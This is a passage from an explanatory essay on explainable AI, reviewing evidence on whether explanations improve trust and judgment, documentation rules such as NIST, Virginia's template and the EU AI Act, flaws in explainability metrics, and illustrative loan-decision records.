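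The correlation doesn't prove that explanations cause trust, either. When the same people rate how well a system explains itself and how much they trust it, those who like the system will tend to rate it highly on both. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. The rest used methods such as interviews and observation, which don't readily produce a correlation. The results also varied far more than sampling error would predict, so 0.196 is an average of quite different relationships.

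Good explanations could even produce a weak correlation. If an explanation shows that a model relies on a hospital's name to detect cancer, trust in that model should fall. Atf and Lewis cite Rudin and colleagues, who argue that readable models may create distrust and that the purpose of such models is to let people decide whether trust is justified. Across a mix of good and bad models, explanations that worked perfectly would raise trust in the good ones and lower it in the bad ones, so the average change might be close to zero.

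Researchers can also misread a rise in trust if they don't consider whether the model was right. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations of a model's predictions raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis take this as a warning that explanations may lead people to rely on incorrect information. But if the model had correctly identified the claims as false, people were right to trust it more.

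### An experiment with imagined court rulings

In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported a much larger effect on trust. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to the UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

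Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust (the emotional side of confidence) rose from 2.72 to 3.60. People's intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they read how it reached its recommendation.

These changes are substantial, but they started from a low level. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, its midpoint is 4, so people given explanations were nearly neutral about the reliability of the process and still leaned slightly towards appealing. They were also imagining a loss, and someone who had really lost a home or custody of a child might find an explanation much less persuasive.

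The experiment can't show whether explanations helped people judge the rulings. For that, the researchers would have had to give some people correct rulings and others incorrect ones, then check whether explanations affected the two groups differently. One measure of improvement would be:

change in discernment = (trust in right rulings − trust in wrong rulings, with explanations) − (the same difference, without explanations)

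If explanations raised trust by 1.4 points for right and wrong rulings alike, the result would be zero. People would trust the court more but be no better at recognizing its mistakes.

The same problem affects the intention to appeal. Suppose a court makes 80 right rulings and 20 wrong ones, and 70 percent of the losers in each group appeal when they get no explanation. An explanation that reduces this to 50 percent in both groups leaves 50 appeals, 10 of them against wrong rulings. Another explanation might reduce appeals against right rulings to 45 percent and leave appeals against wrong ones at 70 percent. That also leaves 50 appeals, but 14 are against wrong rulings. The average fall is the same, but the first explanation leads four more people to accept a wrong ruling.

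Trust ratings are a poor measure of appropriate reliance, even in studies that vary whether the system is right. Spillner and colleagues found that people don't always act on the trust they report.

### Explanations as fair treatment

A court may owe people an explanation even if the explanation doesn't improve anyone's judgment. The loser of a case isn't an operator, because she doesn't decide whether the court uses the AI's recommendation. By giving her reasons, the court gives her something to dispute and treats her as someone who can follow and answer an argument. In the Dublin experiment, respect was the strongest influence the researchers identified, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust.

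Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied people's sense of fairness more directly. Their 4,250 participants in Germany read about a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, an application for a daycare place, and an application to a university. Either a person or an automated system made the decision. Some participants saw no reasons, and others saw one of four kinds:

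- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for the decision
- the criteria and how they applied to this case
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another outcome

Participants rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones overall. Reasons about the individual case made both seem fairer, and worked better than general criteria. These case-specific reasons helped automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap and in some cases effectively closed it. This is evidence that people care about the content of reasons as well as the courtesy of receiving them. But the researchers wrote the reasons for the experiment rather than taking them from a working model, so the results show how fair the decisions seemed, not whether the reasons were faithful.

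Perceived fairness is linked to beliefs about accuracy. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered hearings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human, and that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret reduced the difference. People seemed to see human judges as fairer largely because they believed human judges were more accurate and considered cases more thoroughly. An explanation might therefore make an AI court seem fairer by convincing people that it is accurate, even if it isn't.

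The case for explanations as fair treatment therefore depends on faithfulness. A false reason doesn't respect the person who receives it, even if it makes her feel respected, and it may lead her to appeal on the wrong grounds or give up a good appeal. Atf and Lewis cite Dwyer's distinction between "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives them the relevant information and lets them decide. A court that judged its explanations by how many appeals they prevented would be pursuing trust enforcement.

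### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

There is even less evidence about people whose own cases have involved AI. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how an AI-assisted process had affected an individual in a UK justice setting. The evaluations it reviewed covered the people operating the systems and relied on self-reported time savings and satisfaction.

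Most research on explainable AI doesn't test explanations on people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found 18,254 papers on the subject in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Only 253 had words in their title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original total, reported a human study.

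Some of those studies were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report the number of participants. Many evaluations either consisted of little more than the question "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or compared a new explanation with an obviously worse one. Neither approach would show whether people could use the explanation to find an error.

The 0.7 percent is almost certainly too low, because the keyword search could easily miss human studies. It looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It didn't match the common phrase "user study", nor "participants" or "clinicians", so it would have missed any paper whose abstract described its study only in those terms. It would also have missed papers that mentioned their experiment only in the main text. The researchers also excluded workshop papers and papers not in English.

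Haag's search gives some idea of how many studies Suh and colleagues missed. Before applying the stricter rules for the meta-analysis, Haag had 235 articles that measured people's performance in an experiment, even though the search covered only three types of explanation. That is nearly twice the 128 that Suh and colleagues had, though some of the 235 may have been too recent for them or of a kind they excluded. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7 percent.

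The total of 18,254 has a different problem, because it includes any paper with a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in its title or abstract, unless the search identified it as a review. Some of these papers may have used an existing explanation method to study crops or machine parts, or proposed a faithfulness metric, and made no claim that needed testing with people. A survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered a narrower set of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

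## What model documentation asks for and what it should say

Researchers rarely test explanations on people, so a bank that buys a model usually has to judge its explanations from the developer's documentation. Much of this documentation follows the model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that describes the model's intended uses, its data and how well it performs for different groups of people. Governments have since produced their own requirements and templates. Some require or request explanations and others metrics, but few include a score for the explanations themselves.

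### Requirements in the United States and Europe

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under Measure 2.9, an organization should explain, validate and document its model, and interpret the output in context. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests how to do this. It recommends readable models where possible and a variety of explanation methods, such as feature importance. It also warns that explanations may not summarize a complex system accurately, so organizations should test them for fidelity (faithfulness), consistency and robustness, and try them out on end users. NIST doesn't prescribe formulas or pass marks.

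Other parts of the playbook would make such tests harder to misuse. NIST advises organizations to record how they chose their metrics and which ones they considered but didn't use. A bank that tried five faithfulness metrics and published only the most flattering result would have to mention the other four. The playbook also suggests keeping statistics on how often operators override a system. Like acceptance rates, these don't show whether the operators were right.

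The advice may change because NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a group in the agency's AI consortium will develop standard templates for documenting models, data sets and tests.

The *AI Explainability Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) is a form that developers complete for each AI model and attach to its entry in an AI registry. It has fields for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which score the model's outputs. It also has a field for feature importance scores under "Global Explanation" and one for feature contribution scores under "Local Explanation". The importance and contribution scores are numbers too, but they are explanations, not explainability metrics. The form has no field for how faithful they are to the model, or for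 the method and reference input that produced them, so a developer could complete it with scores that misdescribe the model.

The local field doesn't fit well in a document about a whole model. The state wants developers to review the form every quarter, and a model may decide thousands of cases in that time, each with its own contributions. A developer will probably enter one example or the name of some software. The field would be more useful if it stated where an official can find the explanation for any decision.

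Under Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the organizations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and include any information that helps explain the output. Under Article 86, if a decision involving certain high-risk systems has a serious adverse effect on someone, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

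An amending law postponed the high-risk duties a few days before providers were due to start meeting them in August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay may not formally apply to Article 86, because it is in a different chapter. But Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a refused applicant probably can't rely on it until the classification rules take effect.

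| Requirement | Explanation of the model or its outputs | Metric for the model's accuracy or errors | Metric for the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Measure 2.9 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested, with tests on users |
| Virginia ODGA template | Yes, for the whole model and for single decisions | Yes | No field |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information for interpreting outputs | Yes | Not required |
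| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for the person affected | Not required | Not required |

### A metric that measures concentration

A developer who has to report on "explainability" may want a single number to put in the document. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, offer several. The lead researchers work at Holistic AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI systems. One of their metrics, α-feature importance, is the smallest share of a model's features that carries a set portion of the total importance:

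α-feature importance = (smallest number of features whose importance adds up to at least α of the total) / (number of features)

With α set at 0.8, a score of 0.1 means a tenth of the features carry 80 percent of the importance. Munoz and colleagues treat lower scores as better because a model that depends on a few features is easier to describe. Their models scored between 0.083 and 0.208 on income data and between 0.089 and 0.485 on US crime data. The highest score came from a neural network in which nearly half of the features carried 80 percent of the importance.

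The metric measures how concentrated the importance is, not how faithful the explanation is. Suppose a lender's model adds up penalties from ten inputs. For a typical refused applicant, the penalties are 30, 25, 15, 12, 8, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, totaling 100. A correct explanation lists these numbers beside the right inputs, and the top four add up to 82, so the score is 0.4. The table compares it with two wrong explanations. In one, a software fault has reversed the order of the names, so the 30 appears beside an input that adds only 1. The other gives all the importance to that input.

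| Explanation | Inputs needed to reach 80 percent | α-feature importance (lower is better) | Fall in the total when those inputs are reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 82 |
| Right numbers, reversed names | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Everything on one minor input | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

The formula sorts the numbers by size and doesn't use the names, so reversing the names can't change the score. The explanation that assigns everything to one minor input gets the best score of the three, even though resetting that input barely changes the model's result.

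Munoz and colleagues take the attributions as given and use them to compare models. They state that they aren't evaluating explanation methods. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) treats low complexity and high faithfulness as separate criteria.

The metric can be useful once someone has tested the attributions. A lender whose notices give four reasons could use it to check whether four inputs account for most of what the model does. The lender should also report the number of inputs, because adding ten useless ones to this model would lower the score from 0.4 to 0.2 without making any decision easier to explain.

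### Rewriting "Explainability: SHAP, score 0.87"

If the developer of a lending model writes "Explainability: SHAP, score 0.87" in the model's documentation, a reader learns roughly how the developer produced the explanations, because SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. But the 0.87 could refer to many things. One of the models that Munoz and colleagues trained on the income data had an accuracy of 0.874 and a surrogate fidelity of 0.876. Surrogate fidelity is the share of cases in which a small decision tree gives the same prediction as the model. A reader who saw only one of these numbers, labelled "explainability", couldn't tell which measure it was.

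A usable entry would let an auditor repeat the measurement. The invented entry below is for a model with 20 factors, whose refusal notices name four. Its metric is the share of the gap between a refused applicant and the reference input that disappears when the named factors are reset:

share of gap closed = [s(x) − s(x with the named factors reset)] / [s(x) − s(r)]

Here s is the log-odds of default, x is the refused applicant, and r is the reference input. The numerator is comprehensiveness, and dividing it by the whole gap lets readers compare applicants who missed approval by different amounts.

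| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the explanations cover | Refusals by version 4.2 of the loan model; each explanation names the four factors with the largest Shapley values |
| Metric and direction | Share of gap closed, limited to the range from 0 to 1; higher is better |
| Reference input | Average profile of applicants who only just passed in 2025 |
| Test sample | 2,000 refusals picked at random from January to March 2026, excluding gaps smaller than 0.1 |
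| Average score | 0.87 |
| Score of random explanations | 0.22, from naming four factors at random |
| Spread across cases | Median 0.92; one case in ten below 0.61; average 0.71 for 316 applicants with under two years of credit history and 0.90 for the other 1,684 |
| Other metrics tried | Sufficiency and infidelity, with results attached |
| Test with operators | 40 loan officers, 50 past applications each, model wrong on 10; officers with explanations accepted 88 percent of right outputs and corrected 40 percent of wrong ones, compared with 86 and 41 percent without |

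The sample excludes very small gaps because dividing by a number close to zero gives erratic results.

Without the random score, a reader can't tell whether 0.87 is good. In a model that adds up its factors, naming four of 20 at random closes a fifth of the gap on average. If the model had five factors, naming four at random would close about four-fifths of the gap, and an explanation that scored 0.87 would hardly be better than chance.

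An auditor can use the spread to decide which explanations to examine. Explanations are noticeably less complete for applicants with short credit histories, perhaps because credit history interacts with other factors in the model. This can't be seen from the average of 0.87, and these applicants may have the greatest need to know how to improve their records.

The explanations are fairly faithful by this metric, but the test with operators gave no sign that they help loan officers catch the model's errors. With only 20 officers in each group, the test could have missed a modest effect. If the developer hasn't run such a test, the entry should be "none", so that readers don't mistake a faithfulness score for evidence about decisions. The same fields would suit a monitorability score for a language model's reasoning if the developer also named the monitor used.

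### The entry for one decision

The loan officer who reviews a refusal needs a separate record, since the 0.87 describes 2,000 other applicants. An invented record for one applicant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and the model's role | Refused on 12 May 2026 by a loan officer, after the model recommended refusal |
| Model's estimate | 40 percent chance of default; the limit for approval is 20 percent |
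| Reference input | Average profile of applicants who only just passed in 2025, with an estimate of 18 percent |
| Reasons and their shares of the gap | Two missed payments, 45 percent; card balances at 85 percent of their limits, 27 percent; four credit applications in six months, 13 percent; eight months in current job, 9 percent |
| Check on this explanation | Resetting all four factors lowers the estimate to 19 percent |
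| Effect of correcting one item | Removing the missed payments alone lowers the estimate to 29 percent, which is still above the limit |
| Limits | Describes the model's calculation from the data on file; does not confirm the data, predict a future decision or give the officer's own reasons |

The check applies the same metric to this applicant. Resetting the four factors closes 94 percent of the log-odds gap between her and someone who only just passed, so the reasons account for nearly all of that gap.

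If the missed payments turn out to be an error in the file, the officer knows that correcting it would not by itself bring the estimate below the limit. She couldn't learn this from an ordinary list of reasons. The line about the model's role is there because a person made the decision, and Article 86 covers both the system's part in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The record can't show that the refusal was right, and a different reference could change the order of the reasons. Improving on all four points also doesn't guarantee her a loan, since the bank may have replaced the model by the time she applies again.

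### Should everyone use the same metrics?

Even with the fuller entry, a regulator would struggle to compare ten banks if each had chosen a different metric. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that reliable, standardized metrics are essential for holding developers to account. Without them, developers can adjust a test's settings until their own method does well, or tune explanations to a metric without making them describe the model any better. A common test would remove much of that freedom and make the banks' scores comparable. Seth and Sankarapu also want separate benchmarks for fields such as finance and healthcare, with metrics that account for human judgment.

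They see Article 13 as a clear sign that standards are needed. The article requires systems whose output people can interpret, but a score isn't necessarily the best way to show that they can. A hospital might learn more from watching its doctors use the system.

The main difficulty is that sound metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did for the refused loan. If a regulator made one of them compulsory, it would be deciding what a notice should tell applicants, perhaps without realizing it. Banks would also design their explanations around the compulsory metric. NIST warns that metrics in general can be oversimplified or gamed, and one with legal consequences would be an obvious target for gaming.

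These objections apply mainly to a single compulsory score. A regulator could instead standardize the procedure by fixing the reference input, the sampling method and the comparison with random explanations, and still let banks report several metrics. Credit refusals would be a sensible place to start because the law already establishes who the reader is and roughly what she needs to know, which it doesn't do for "explainability" in general.

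### Stating the problem first

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, updated April 2026) argues that researchers usually work in the wrong order. They design an algorithm, call its output an explanation, and then look for uses. Nothing outside the algorithm defines a correct answer. The paper proposes that researchers find out what users need to know, express it as a formal problem, and only then design a method. They could test the method on artificial data for which they already know the correct explanation. Improvements such as robustness would come last.

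*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, similarly finds no consensus even on what counts as an explanation. Its example is LIME, whose users have to decide which altered inputs count as close to the original. The results depend on this choice, but it isn't clear which aspect of the explanation it is supposed to control.

Haufe and colleagues' main evidence concerns suppressor variables, inputs that carry no information about the outcome but help a model correct another input. Suppose a lender wants to know how much money applicants had on payday, and each applicant spends £20 a day afterwards. An applicant who had £500 on payday and applies 15 days later has a balance of £200. The model adds back 15 times £20 and gets £500. The number of days since payday carries no information about whether she is a good borrower. But if an evaluator resets that number to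 zero and leaves the balance at £200, the model's estimate falls by £300. Many attribution methods would therefore give the number of days a high score, and their explanations would do well on a faithfulness metric that resets inputs.

Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other popular methods can all assign importance to suppressors. Simple models have the same problem. The lender's rule is a single addition that anyone can read, but they could still misunderstand why it includes the number of days. A loan officer might conclude that the bank penalizes people who apply late in the month. The applicant might wait until her next payday to reapply, when her balance would be £500 and the number of days would be zero, but the model's estimate would be the same.

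The confusion could be serious in an audit for discrimination. If an attribution assigns importance to an applicant's sex, the model may be treating women worse, or it may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another input. An auditor has to find out which, and she can't do so from the attribution alone. Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for attributions used for such purposes: a feature should be assigned importance only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They describe methods that meet this requirement under stated conditions.

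The attribution in the example may still be faithful. The model does use the number of days, and anyone removing unused inputs from the model would need to know that. The mistake is to treat a fact about the model's calculation as a fact about borrowers. Haufe and colleagues are right that developers rarely say which kind of fact an explanation gives, and that faithfulness metrics can't prevent this mistake.

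Formal definitions have limits too. Nobody can prove that a definition matches what users need, so Haufe and colleagues recommend writing it with people from several disciplines. Some well-defined problems also can't be solved with the data a bank has. They cite work by Karimi and colleagues on finding the smallest real-life change that would reverse a model's decision. This generally requires complete knowledge of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another, which is rarely available. A bank still has to send refusal notices, but it can partly follow the proposal by stating what its explanation claims, as the record above does by claiming to describe only the model's calculation.

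### Certifying performance instead

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose putting more effort into verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They would stop using after-the-fact explanations of complex models to win users' trust. They argue that people can reasonably rely on a system that performs consistently, even if they don't understand it. Doctors already prescribe some medicines that aren't fully understood, because trials have shown that they work.

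The experiments on people support this position, since explanations added little to the performance of people who already had AI advice. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021. It found that systems helped users most when users could interact with and adapt them, but few systems allowed this.

They also argue, too strongly, that any after-the-fact explanation of a black-box model must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their reason is that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would by definition no longer be a black box. But a statement can be accurate about one aspect of a model without reproducing the rest. For example, an auditor can verify that resetting four factors lowers an applicant's estimate from 40 to 19 percent even if nobody can follow the calculation in between.

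Certification also can't do everything that explanations do. If tests show that a model is right on 95 percent of applications, it will still make about 50 mistakes in every thousand, and the certificate doesn't identify them. A refused applicant in the United States is entitled to the reasons for the refusal, however well the model performs on average. Tests can also miss a model's faults. The cancer detector that relied on the hospital's name could do very well on new scans from the same hospitals, and a heatmap might reveal the problem sooner. Afroogh and colleagues would probably accept that last point, because they exclude debugging from their criticism and want to reserve technical analysis of models for specialists.

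A certificate for the model alone would also leave out the people who use it. If a bank's model were 95 percent accurate, but loan officers rejected a tenth of its right outputs and corrected half of its wrong ones, the bank's decisions would be right 88 percent of the time. The bank would have to test the officers and the model together to find this out.
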